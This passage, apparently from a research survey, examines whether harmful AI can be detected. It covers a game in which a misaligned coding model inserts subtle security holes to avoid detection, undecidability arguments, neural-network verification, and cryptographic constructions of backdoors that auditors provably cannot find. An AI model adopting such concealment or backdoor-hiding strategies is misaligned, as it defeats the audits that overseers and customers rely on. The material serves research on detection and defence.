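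This version assumes that the company recognises every insecure program. Kovařík and colleagues then add an option called "pretend", in which the model does whatever best serves its aims without any risk of detection. For example, it might insert a hole too subtle for the company to distinguish from secure code. The model gains less from this than from a blatant hole but more than from secure code. A model with bad aims therefore never writes secure code, and either pretends or inserts a blatant hole and risks detection.

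The formula for the simpler game shows that the model does best by pretending every time if a subtle hole is worth at least 1/1,001 of a point. If it is worth a hundredth of a point, for example, the model puts a subtle hole in all 10,000 programs, is certain to pass every test, and earns 100 points. The company learns nothing from the tests, so its suspicion should still be 50%.

Running a million tests instead of a thousand would make blatant holes riskier for the model to insert, but not subtle ones. The model would then pretend even if a subtle hole were worth only a millionth as much as a blatant one. To change this, the company would have to get better at recognising holes, since the model can no longer insert a kind of hole without risk once the company learns to spot it.

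## Whether computability theory rules out a general detector

Most of the limits discussed so far apply to evaluators who see only a model's behaviour. Several researchers have argued that no general method of detecting harmful systems can exist, even for an evaluator with white-box access and unlimited time. Their arguments derive from a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

### The halting problem

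Some programs finish and others run forever. A short program can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It halts if such a number exists and otherwise runs forever, so determining whether it halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. Running the program may not settle the conjecture, because a program that is still running after a year might halt the next day.

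The halting problem is to write a single program that always correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether that program would halt on that input. Turing proved that no such program can exist. If there were one, H, it could be used to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program would halt when given its own text. If H answers yes, Contrary loops forever, and if H answers no, Contrary halts. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H answers about it. H is wrong in either case, so it can't exist. A yes-or-no problem like this one, for which no program answers every case correctly, is called undecidable.

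### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this by proving that every non-trivial behavioural property of programs is undecidable, a result now called Rice's theorem. A property is behavioural if it depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Gives a harmful reply to at least one input" meets both conditions, provided "harmful" is defined precisely.

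The proof shows that a detector for the property would solve the halting problem. Start with a program called Silent that runs forever on every input, and suppose that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead, since a detector for one is a detector for the other.) Some program does have the property, so pick one and call it Bad. To find out whether a program T halts on an input i, write a new program, N, that handles any input in two steps:

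1. Run T on i and throw away the result.
2. Run Bad on the input that N received.

If T halts on i, N always reaches the second step and behaves exactly like Bad, so it has the property. If T doesn't halt on i, N never finishes the first step and behaves like Silent, so it lacks the property. Running the detector on N would therefore determine whether T halts on i. No program can do that for every T and i, so no such detector exists.

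In terms of the six-part definition, the class of models here is all programs, and the evaluator has white-box access and no deadline. Allowing the detector a small chance of error doesn't help. If a detector tossed coins and was wrong about each program at most 1% of the time, another program could go through the possible sequences of tosses and take the majority verdict, which would always be right.

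If a program gives a harmful reply to any input, an evaluator who can recognise such replies can still find one eventually. The evaluator runs the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on. But if the search has found nothing so far, the evaluator can't tell whether the program is harmless or the search needs more time. Rice's theorem therefore rules out a general way of certifying that a program has no such faults.

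### Computer viruses

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades before AI safety researchers did. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, used the word "virus" for any program that infects others, which means changing them so that they contain a copy of it, whether exact or altered. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had shown that perfect detection is impossible. Given any supposed detector, someone can write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as "not a virus".

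This result has little bearing on whether any one virus can be detected. Cohen's sample virus put the line "1234567" at the start of each file it infected, so users could protect themselves by refusing to run files that began with that line. An attacker who knew about this defence could change the line to "123456". Cohen concluded that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, but no scheme can detect every virus. Viruses therefore have fault-by-fault detectability but not uniform detectability.

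In 2000 two IBM researchers, Chess and White, found an exception to the first half of that conclusion. The virus in their paper, *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, is a family of programs, each of which can eventually produce all the others. Every member contains a replaceable subroutine, which it runs on its own text. If the subroutine returns "infected", the program exits. Otherwise it replaces the subroutine with a random program and spreads. For any proposed detector, some program in this form has that detector as its subroutine. If the detector flags this program, the program exits, so the alarm was false. If the detector passes the program, the program spreads, so the detector has missed a case. Even people who have a sample of the virus and understand it completely can't write an error-free detector for it.

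This doesn't contradict the trivial claim that each faulty program has some test that reveals it, because the virus here is an infinite family and the detector must be right about every possible program. Chess and White thought the practical impact was small, because nobody would complain if antivirus software flagged a harmless program that was nearly identical to a virus and contained a copy of the antivirus software. They thought Cohen's theorem was mainly useful as a reason to dismiss, without further study, any product said to detect every virus, known and unknown.

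### From viruses to AI

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to AI. It defines the "harming problem" as deciding whether a program R will harm humans when given an input D, and proves that no algorithm solves this problem for every R and D. The proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary computation and harms humans if the computation halts, so predicting the harm requires predicting whether the computation halts. To extend the result to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that such a machine can run any program and that harming humans is one of its possible actions.

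A machine that fits this description is dangerous on some inputs, because one of the programs it can run harms people, so a detector that flagged it would be right. But nobody can decide in general which inputs would lead to harm. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping the machine when there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise. A controller that stopped every harmful run and many harmless ones would fail this definition, but it might be acceptable to the people it protected.

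Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, define alignment using a "judge", a program that approves or rejects each output given its input. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. They prove that if the judge is non-trivial, no verifier can decide this for every possible model. They conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's design instead of checking an arbitrary model afterwards, not that aligned AI is impossible.

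Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only what a machine outputs, while the traits people care about may also depend on how it computes. For example, a machine might write a secret into its memory and then erase it, so that an onlooker learns the secret even though it never appears in an output. A self-driving bus that takes too long to react in an emergency may kill its passengers, even if its eventual decision is good. Rice's theorem doesn't determine whether such traits are decidable, so Fox thinks Alfonseca and colleagues reached their conclusion too quickly. But Fox also proves that some traits the theorem doesn't cover are undecidable.

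Fox's objection makes little difference for faults that show in a model's replies. Suppose N is changed so that, on an input of length n, it runs T on i for n steps, then gives a harmful reply if T has finished and a harmless one otherwise. N always answers promptly, but it is harmful on some input exactly when T halts on i. So if inputs can be of any length, harmfulness remains undecidable even when models must answer promptly.

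The most ambitious argument, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026), is meant to rule out the reply that real computers are finite. It relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about which statements in first-order logic (a standard formal language) are true in finite structures, such as a grid recording each step of a computation. For any Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer), one can write a statement that is true in some finite structure if and only if the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no general method can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations.

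The theorem covers all statements and finite structures of every size. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether a safety property holds in any one fixed structure. A company checking whether its model is safe on its own servers doesn't need a guarantee for every possible computer. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI able to modify itself might turn into any of them, and offers a second theorem that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will be safe if and only if the present one is.

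That theorem also covers programs whose present safety is unknown, and this uncertainty can account for all of the difficulty. Suppose a program counts as safe only if it answers a certain question, and the rule replaces every program with one that never answers any question. The theorem applies to this rule, but anyone who knows that a program is safe now also knows that its successor won't be. For other rules, whether the successor will be safe is undecidable even when the current program is certified as safe. A developer could still prevent a system from installing a new version until someone had checked it.

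### One model is not every program

Fox points out that Rice's theorem doesn't rule out establishing whether a *particular* program has a property. The answer for a single program is either yes or no, so either a one-line program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, though people may not know which, as with Rogaway's collision-finding program.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem to show how hard these questions are, but it has since become a good example of how such questions can be settled in specific cases. The problem asks for the largest number of symbols that a very simple machine with a given number of internal states can write before it halts. No algorithm solves it for every number of states. In 2016, researchers believed that the last 40 or so unresolved machines with five states ran forever, but they couldn't prove it. In 2024, an online collaboration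 settled all of them with a computer-checked proof.

A particular program can still be impossible to prove harmless. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and does something terrible if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem this can't be proved from those axioms. The example works only because the search may go on forever.

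A language model on its own doesn't run forever. It performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, it accepts prompts only up to a maximum length, and the software around it can cut off its reply. Melo and colleagues note that if the input is at most L bits long, an evaluator could in theory run the judge on the model's output for each of roughly 2^L inputs. Alignment is therefore decidable for a fixed model with bounded prompts and replies, so computability theory doesn't rule out detection in that case, although trying every prompt is physically impossible.

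Designers can also restrict themselves to systems they can check. A checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" can be right every time it answers "safe", and Rice's theorem implies only that it will fail to approve some safe programs. Compilers for many programming languages already reject some programs that would have run without trouble. Cohen observed that a system whose only function is to display files can't be infected. Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from components and operations proved to be aligned, or putting a judge between the model and the user and replacing each output it rejects with a harmless one.

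Alfonseca and colleagues answer that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty can't be so limited. This doesn't follow from their theorem, since many useful programs written in general-purpose languages are easy to check. But it is a fair description of current AI, because developers train their models instead of assembling them from proven parts. Melo and colleagues' filter needs a judge that recognises every harmful reply, and they acknowledge that defining that judge is the main difficulty.

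### Models that run in a loop

Companies increasingly use language models as agents. Software feeds a model's output back to it as new input, lets it store notes in files, and runs the code and web searches it specifies. The model still does a fixed amount of work per token, but the loop may repeat without a fixed limit. Melo and colleagues warn that such a loop can reintroduce undecidability, even if the model inside it always halts.

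A user might ask an agent to run a program and delete the company's database when the program finishes. If the agent obeys, predicting whether it will delete the database means predicting whether the program will finish, which is the halting problem. An agent with unlimited storage can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can predict for every task whether the agent will do harm.

Real computers have finite storage, and an operator can limit the number of steps an agent runs. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state when it reaches the limit. This makes questions about the agent's behaviour decidable again, but not easy to answer. A memory of one million bits, which is less than a typical photograph takes up, has 2^1,000,000 possible states. The agent's behaviour also depends on what websites and other people send back, so the evaluator has to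 consider every possible response as well as every possible task.

An operator can have software or a person check each action before the agent carries it out, instead of predicting the whole run in advance. The agent would then have to stop for approval before deleting the database. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because each check concerns a single proposed action. This method works only if the checker can recognise a harmful action, including a step that looks harmless by itself but does damage in combination with others.

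### Finite but still hard

Trying every input is the crudest way to check a finite system, but in the worst case there is probably no much faster way, even for networks far simpler than a language model. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks made of ReLUs, units that output the sum of their weighted inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They examined the problem of determining whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range. For a safety check, the output range would be the harmful one.

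They show that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes" answer, as it can check a completed sudoku. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has variables that are true (1) or false (0) and a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". A single ReLU can test this condition by computing 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C)), which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. The network adds the results for all n conditions. Its output can reach n only if some assignment satisfies every condition, so anyone who can determine whether the output reaches n for some input can also determine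 whether the puzzle has a solution.

The inputs must be exactly 0 or 1, whereas networks normally accept the values in between too. One more ReLU per variable fixes this by computing x − 2·max(0, x − ½), which for inputs from 0 to 1 is zero only at the two ends, and the check requires this to be zero. (The extra units that Katz and colleagues describe would let through every value from 0 to 1, but the error is easy to repair and the theorem stands.)

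If a network is harmful only when its output reaches n, the solution to the puzzle is its trigger. Anyone can verify a trigger by running the network on it once. There may be no comparably short way to show that a network has no trigger, since the checker may have to rule out an enormous number of cases.

These cases arise because each ReLU is either active, passing its total on, or inactive, giving 0. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But n ReLUs have 2^n combinations of states, and according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a general-purpose solver may consider all of them.

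### What worst-case hardness implies

If no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, then no fast method correctly checks *every* ReLU network. This doesn't determine how hard it is to check one particular network, or the networks that training usually produces. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, giving about 2 × 10^90 combinations. The method delays splitting into cases as long as it can, and in practice it could ignore many of the ReLUs. It proved, for example, that a network always gives the all-clear if the other aircraft is far enough away. The proof covers a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds, which no finite list of test flights could do.

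Accepting some errors can also make a hard problem easy. Spinellis proved that reliably identifying a known virus that mutates is NP-complete, even if the virus's length is bounded. The proof uses a virus that tries solutions to a logic puzzle as it reproduces. A detector that flags every file with the same general form as this virus would raise some false alarms, but its running time would only be proportional to the file's length.

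Worst-case results matter more if somebody is trying to produce the worst case. There is no obvious reason ordinary training would put a hard logic puzzle in a network, but an attacker has a reason to. An attacker can also choose the solution first and build the puzzle around it, and so know the trigger that the evaluator has to search for. NP-completeness guarantees only that some puzzles are hard to solve, which may not include the ones built this way, so cryptographers rely on stronger assumptions.

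### How far formal verification reaches

Researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on this July's round, which ranked thirteen tools. A typical task is to prove that no small change to a given image will make a network classify it differently. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The time limits for a benchmark's tasks can total at most six hours, enough for 100 tasks of 3.6 minutes each, for example.

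The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits on each unit's value across the whole range of inputs. If these limits rule out the forbidden range of outputs, the proof is finished. Otherwise the tool splits the problem into cases, which gives tighter limits in each, and repeats the calculation. The benchmarks include the drone networks and the image classifier VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights, compared with many billions in large language models. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

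Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the network that people run. Many of the tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after each operation, and different software can round differently. This year the organisers therefore ran every proposed counterexample on one fixed version of the software. They gave full points for counterexamples that missed the forbidden range by no more than 0.0001, but didn't let these near misses overturn another tool's proof. They acknowledge that no verdict on such borderline cases holds for every implementation.

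These tools also require the forbidden outputs to be written as numerical conditions, such as one score being higher than another. Such a condition is easy to write for a misread stop sign, but nobody knows how to write one for "helps someone make a weapon".

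## Backdoors that provably cannot be detected

Even if verification tools can one day handle much larger networks, cryptography gives a reason to think they would still miss some faults that somebody had hidden on purpose. When cryptographers create a secret key, they rely on problems that are almost always hard for anyone without the key.

### Two definitions

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to use these problems to prove that a model can contain a backdoor no feasible audit would find. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loan applications. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built the model to approve any application if the applicant changes a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of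 the amount, in a way that only the company can work out. The company sells these changes to applicants. Accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor because hardly any honest application contains the right details by chance.

The formal definition compares an honest training procedure, which produces only a model, with a dishonest one, which also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient evaluator can do more than negligibly better than chance at telling which procedure produced a given model.

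"Efficient" means that the evaluator's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, n. A margin is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n, as 1/2^n does. The evaluator may know exactly how the dishonest procedure works, but not its secret choices. In terms of the six-part definition of "detectable", any efficient test flags backdoored models almost exactly as often as honest ones, so its false-positive and false-negative rates add up to almost 1.

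Goldwasser and colleagues define black-box and white-box undetectability, which differ in the evaluator's access to the model. White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve.

### Why a detector would break a code

The proofs work by reduction, like the proof of Rice's theorem from the halting problem. They show that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe nobody can solve in feasible time.

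For black-box access, that problem is forging a digital signature. A signature is a number attached to a message. Only the holder of a secret key can produce it, but anyone can check it. The backdoored model differs from the honest one only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so an evaluator who found even one such input would have forged a signature. If efficient evaluators can't forge signatures, every answer they get is the one the honest model would have given. The result applies to any classifier, however the company trained it. Even someone who has seen many customers use the backdoor can't produce a new input that activates it.

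Access to the weights may expose a backdoor of this kind. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that checks its input for a password. Anyone who reads the model's description can see the password.

The white-box proof therefore uses a different, older kind of model called random Fourier features, which passes each input through a large table of random numbers and trains only a simple final layer. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. An honest table is like a set of points drawn from a round cloud in many dimensions. The dishonest table is drawn from a cloud that looks the same from almost every angle but bunches into thin, evenly spaced layers along one secret direction. Telling the two clouds apart is a version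 of a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE).

A detector for the backdoor would solve this problem as follows:

1. Take a table of numbers that came from one of the two clouds, without knowing which.
2. Use it as the model's random numbers, and train the final layer honestly.
3. If the table came from the round cloud, the result is an honest model. If it came from the layered one, the result is a backdoored model.
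4. Run the detector on the model. Its verdict reveals which cloud the table came from.

A fast method for solving CLWE would also let at least quantum computers solve certain lattice problems quickly. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a very short step between two points when the grid's description contains only long ones. Cryptographers have tried for decades to find a fast method for these lattice problems and failed.

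The construction is not hard to carry out. In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues reported building it with ordinary scientific software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. They compared the weights and behaviour of backdoored and clean models and found no evidence of a detectable difference. This is a useful check that the published algorithms work, but it covers only a handful of statistical tests. Only the reduction rules out detection by every other efficient test, and Collins and colleagues didn't try to reproduce its link to lattice problems.

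Goldwasser and colleagues also conclude that undetectable backdoors could prevent efficient tests from certifying that a classifier lacks a fault. Image classifiers often have adversarial examples, which are inputs that get a wrong answer because of a tiny change. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, meaning they had no adversarial examples. If an undetectable backdoor existed for that method, a dishonest trainer could produce a classifier in which *every* input had an adversarial example. Any efficient test that passed the robust classifiers would pass the backdoored ones about equally often.

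### Obfuscated and pre-trained networks

Few people would use random Fourier features to build a modern AI system. The other white-box construction from 2022 applies only to ReLU networks with random weights and a single hidden layer. Researchers have since tried to construct undetectable backdoors for more realistic models.

The construction by Kalavasis and colleagues works with any training method, provided the owner then scrambles the network with an indistinguishability obfuscator. The obfuscator rewrites a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of two identically behaving programs of the same size the result came from. Companies might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. If honest companies did it routinely, a dishonest one could hide a backdoor that nobody could detect even with all the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language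 models using steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions purely theoretical, since obfuscation of this strength is far too slow to use. An auditor could also simply refuse to approve any scrambled model.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to add a backdoor to already trained image classifiers, including commonly used types. The attacker changes some of the weights and adds random noise to hide the changes. The paper proves that telling the result from a clean model with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of spotting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many measurements. Three existing detection methods did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 (guessing scores 0). On one standard image dataset, the backdoor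 worked more than 93% of the time.

The comparison with a *noisy* clean model matters because developers don't normally add noise to finished weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a fair detector shouldn't reject a model for harmless noise. That is true of a detector that must never raise a false alarm, but a cautious buyer might insist on weights without noise. The backdoored models were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, so a buyer who knew the original's score could notice the larger drops.

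### Tampering that leaves almost no trace

In these white-box results, the evidence of tampering is in the weights and an evaluator with unlimited computing could extract it. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, described backdoors for which even unlimited computing would hardly help. Their proof covers deep networks that satisfy three constraints:

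- The first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses n input values into a smaller number, m. Training doesn't change it.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so inputs to them that are close together give outputs that are close together, and the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

Bogdanov and colleagues defend these assumptions as reasonable. Random compression is a standard way to shrink data while roughly preserving its geometry, and some developers already limit how much each layer can stretch distances to make networks more robust. However, language models don't usually have a random first layer that stays fixed during training.

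The backdoor is also unusual in that its key provides a large change to an input that leaves the output almost the same, rather than a tiny change that alters the output. An attacker could use it to make a system treat two very different things as a match. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the network's outputs for a picture of an ankle boot and its altered copy were much closer together than its outputs for two ordinary pictures of ankle boots.

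The dishonest trainer changes only how the first layer's random numbers are generated. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest difference any test, however slow, can achieve between its chance of flagging a backdoored model and its chance of flagging an honest one.

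For example, if a network compresses a million pixel values into 100 numbers, √(m/n) is 0.01. Suppose the ignored factors came to 1, and an auditor with every weight and unlimited time initially thought the model equally likely to be honest or backdoored. The auditor could then judge it correctly at most 50.5% of the time. With ten models from the same trainer, either all honest or all backdoored, that limit would rise to 55%. The margin over chance is small, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographers' sense because it shrinks only as a power of the network's size. Unlike the 2022 guarantee, this one holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power, but it leaves a larger margin for detection.

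Computing limits do matter for finding the change that the key provides. An auditor with unlimited time could find it by trying every possibility. But under standard assumptions about lattices, no efficient method can find any pair of distinct inputs whose outputs are nearly as close together as the key makes them. The trainer's advantage grows exponentially with n/m. The 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features gives the trainer little advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues note that somebody without its key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

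### A secret that isn't in the weights

An auditor with unlimited time could find such a pair of inputs and still not know whether the trainer was dishonest, because honestly trained models contain such pairs too.

A counting argument shows why. If the first layer compresses 30 input values, each 0 or 1, into three numbers, there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible inputs. Dividing the range of each number into 1,000 equal intervals gives a billion combinations of intervals. There are more inputs than combinations, so at least two inputs must share a combination and agree on all three numbers to within a thousandth of the range. With 300 input values instead of 30, two inputs must agree to within about 10^−30 of the range. The later layers roughly preserve distances, so the final outputs for the two inputs are also extremely close.

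The first layer only multiplies and adds, so adding the difference between those two inputs to any input has the same tiny effect on the layer's output. That one difference therefore gives every input a matching partner, as long as the result stays within the permitted range. The dishonest trainer's key is such a difference. The counting argument proves that one exists in every network of this kind but gives no practical way of finding it.

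All these models therefore have the harmful property that an auditor would look for, and a detector could correctly flag every one just by reading the design. But it couldn't determine whether anybody knows the weak spot, and the practical danger depends on that. A trainer who knows the weak spot can exploit it at will, whereas if nobody knows it or can find it, it is as harmless as the unknown factors of RSA-2048. The useful evidence is then mostly outside the model, in the trainer's files or in a record of where the random numbers came from.

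Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a trainer could also use the secret honestly. The trainer could reveal it to prove that they made the model, and anyone could check the proof by running the model on two inputs.

This conclusion doesn't extend to every backdoor. In the black-box construction, the honest model gives an ordinary answer to a signed input and the backdoored model gives the opposite one, so only the backdoored model has the fault. The same would be true of a coding model trained to insert security holes when given a secret phrase. Such a model contains a fault for an auditor to find, though finding it may be infeasible.

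All the proofs also assume that the trainer, or someone else with access to the weights, is trying to hide something. They don't establish how often ordinary training would produce an equally well-hidden fault by chance. A company that trains its own models and trusts its staff is therefore in a better position than the bank, which has to trust an outsider.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

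The bank wants to know whether a model is sound before using it. Judging one suspicious input when it arrives is easier, and that is the defender's task in the detection game from Christiano and colleagues. In that game the trigger is chosen at random, and the defender could not succeed without this rule.

To see why, take a class of functions that each answer yes to exactly one of a million inputs. Suppose the attacker could pick a trigger and then an original function that answers yes to it. The attacker plants the backdoor by moving the yes to a random other input, which removes the only thing that set the trigger apart. The defender sees a function with one yes in a random place, along with an input that gets a no. An unaltered function with an ordinary input looks exactly the same, so the defender can only guess whether there is a backdoor.

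In the actual game, the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to the original function. That function almost certainly outputs "no" on the trigger, so the altered one must output "yes". A defender who flags any input that produces a "yes" will be wrong only about once in a million games. Real attackers can often choose their triggers, though, so a defence that works in this game may still fail against them.

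How well an unlimited defender can do depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class of functions, a measure of the class's flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For example, the rules that approve a loan if the applicant's income is above some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1. For a single applicant, some rule approves them and another refuses them, but no rule approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer one. A class with one rule for each possible list of decisions on 1,000 applicants, and no other rules, has a VC dimension of 1,000.

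Christiano and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is d and the alteration affects at most a share ε of inputs, the best defender fails with probability d × ε, up to a constant factor, or 1/2 if that is lower. The threshold is therefore at an ε of about 1/d. The defender can usually detect a much rarer alteration when the trigger arrives, but may miss a more common one.

Suppose d = 1,000 and an alteration affects one input in a million. The defender collects 250,000 random examples of the function's answers and uses them to predict the correct answer for the suspicious input. With a good prediction method, the error rate is at most d divided by the number of examples, or 0.4%. The batch has about a 22% chance of including an altered example, which could spoil the prediction, but the defender can remove almost all of that risk by repeating the process with fresh batches and taking a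 majority vote. The defender is then wrong at most about 1% of the time.

If the alteration instead affects one input in a thousand, d × ε is 1. An attacker with a list of 1,000 unrelated decisions can then change one, and the other 999 give no information about what it was before. A modern neural network's VC dimension is at least roughly as large as its number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights, the theorem guarantees success only against alterations much rarer than one in a billion. A long secret phrase could easily be that rare, but the defender would need an impractical number of examples.

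Computing time is the more serious problem. For a class of functions rich enough to include obfuscated programs, efficient defence fails even against very rare alterations. The proof combines an obfuscator with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its key. A programmer can "puncture" the key so that it works on every input except one, and the missing answer still looks like a coin toss to someone with the punctured key.

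The construction starts with an obfuscated program that computes a pseudorandom function. It replaces the function's key with one punctured at the trigger input and stores the correct answer for that input separately in the program. The program behaves as before, so obfuscation hides the replacement from the defender. The construction then reverses the stored answer. A defender who could detect the reversal could also tell the correct answer from a coin toss, which the pseudorandom function rules out. The defender therefore can't tell the resulting backdoored program from the original, even when looking at the trigger.

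Reading the model helps a lot for simpler classes. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can protect any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, and that some classes can be defended even though they can't be learned. They also give a very fast defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, an alteration that affects few of them must come after a long series of questions. The defender can flag any input that gets that far, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Large neural networks are somewhere between decision trees and obfuscated programs, and nobody knows how close they are to either.

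### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to disable any backdoor it has. Christiano and colleagues describe a method for doing this that Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan published in 2024. The method needs only black-box access to the model and doesn't determine whether the model had a backdoor.

A standard trick for linear functions shows how this is possible. Suppose a model should multiply its input by seven, but a backdoor makes it give a wrong answer for 123. The user picks a random number, say 500,000, and asks about 500,123 and 500,000 instead. The answers are 3,500,861 and 3,500,000, and their difference is 861, the correct answer for 123. If the arithmetic wraps round like a clock, adding a random number to any input gives a completely random number, so each input the model receives is random. A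 backdoor on one input in a million then spoils the result at most about twice in a million tries, even when the user's original input was the trigger.

The 2024 work does this for functions that are close to linear or close to polynomial, producing an answer that is accurate on average for whatever input the user has. For another class of functions, it can build an entire clean model. The method requires some knowledge of the correct answers, such as that they are nearly linear. Nobody has a similar description of the correct reply to a request for medical advice, so the method as it stands doesn't carry over to chatbots.

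Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss other remedies, the first of which is to check the training instead of the model. The trainer can prove mathematically that it ran an agreed algorithm correctly, using random numbers provided by the customer or a group of independent servers. This would defeat the white-box backdoors that depend on tampering with those numbers. The weak spots that Bogdanov and colleagues found would still exist, but nobody would know them. However, the proofs require much more computing than the training itself, and they don't help a customer who relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the algorithm.

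Another remedy is to add random noise to each input, which can mask the small changes that activate a backdoor. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes are. An attacker who expects the noise can prepare for it, and too much noise ruins the model's answers to ordinary inputs. Further training is even less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature-based backdoors can persist through it, and in experiments by Choudhary and colleagues it weakened the backdoors only in some cases.

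### How safe the assumptions are

Each proof depends on an assumption that some problem is hard.

| Models | What the auditor sees | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers only | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Random Fourier features | All weights | Problems on unstructured lattices are hard |
| Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | All weights | Planted clique is hard |
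| Trained image classifiers with added noise | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Obfuscated networks | All weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Deep networks with a random compressing first layer | All weights | Nothing, for hiding the tampering; unstructured lattice problems are hard, for hiding the weak spots |

Planted clique is the problem of telling whether someone has hidden a group of people who all know each other in a crowd where a coin toss determines whether each other pair know each other. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

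Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. People are confident that they are hard because attempts to solve them have failed, and AI has recently made such attempts much more powerful.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that unreleased Claude models had helped find. The most prominent paper gives a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices. Structured lattices have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient, and the best practical attacks had more or less ignored those properties (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). The new algorithm exploits them and applies to some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which are structured relatives of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from many slightly inaccurate equations.

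In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers reviewed the papers. If the structure's rank stays fixed, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), faster than any fixed power of n but far slower than exponentially. The algorithm is not a practical threat, since even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of the current standards.

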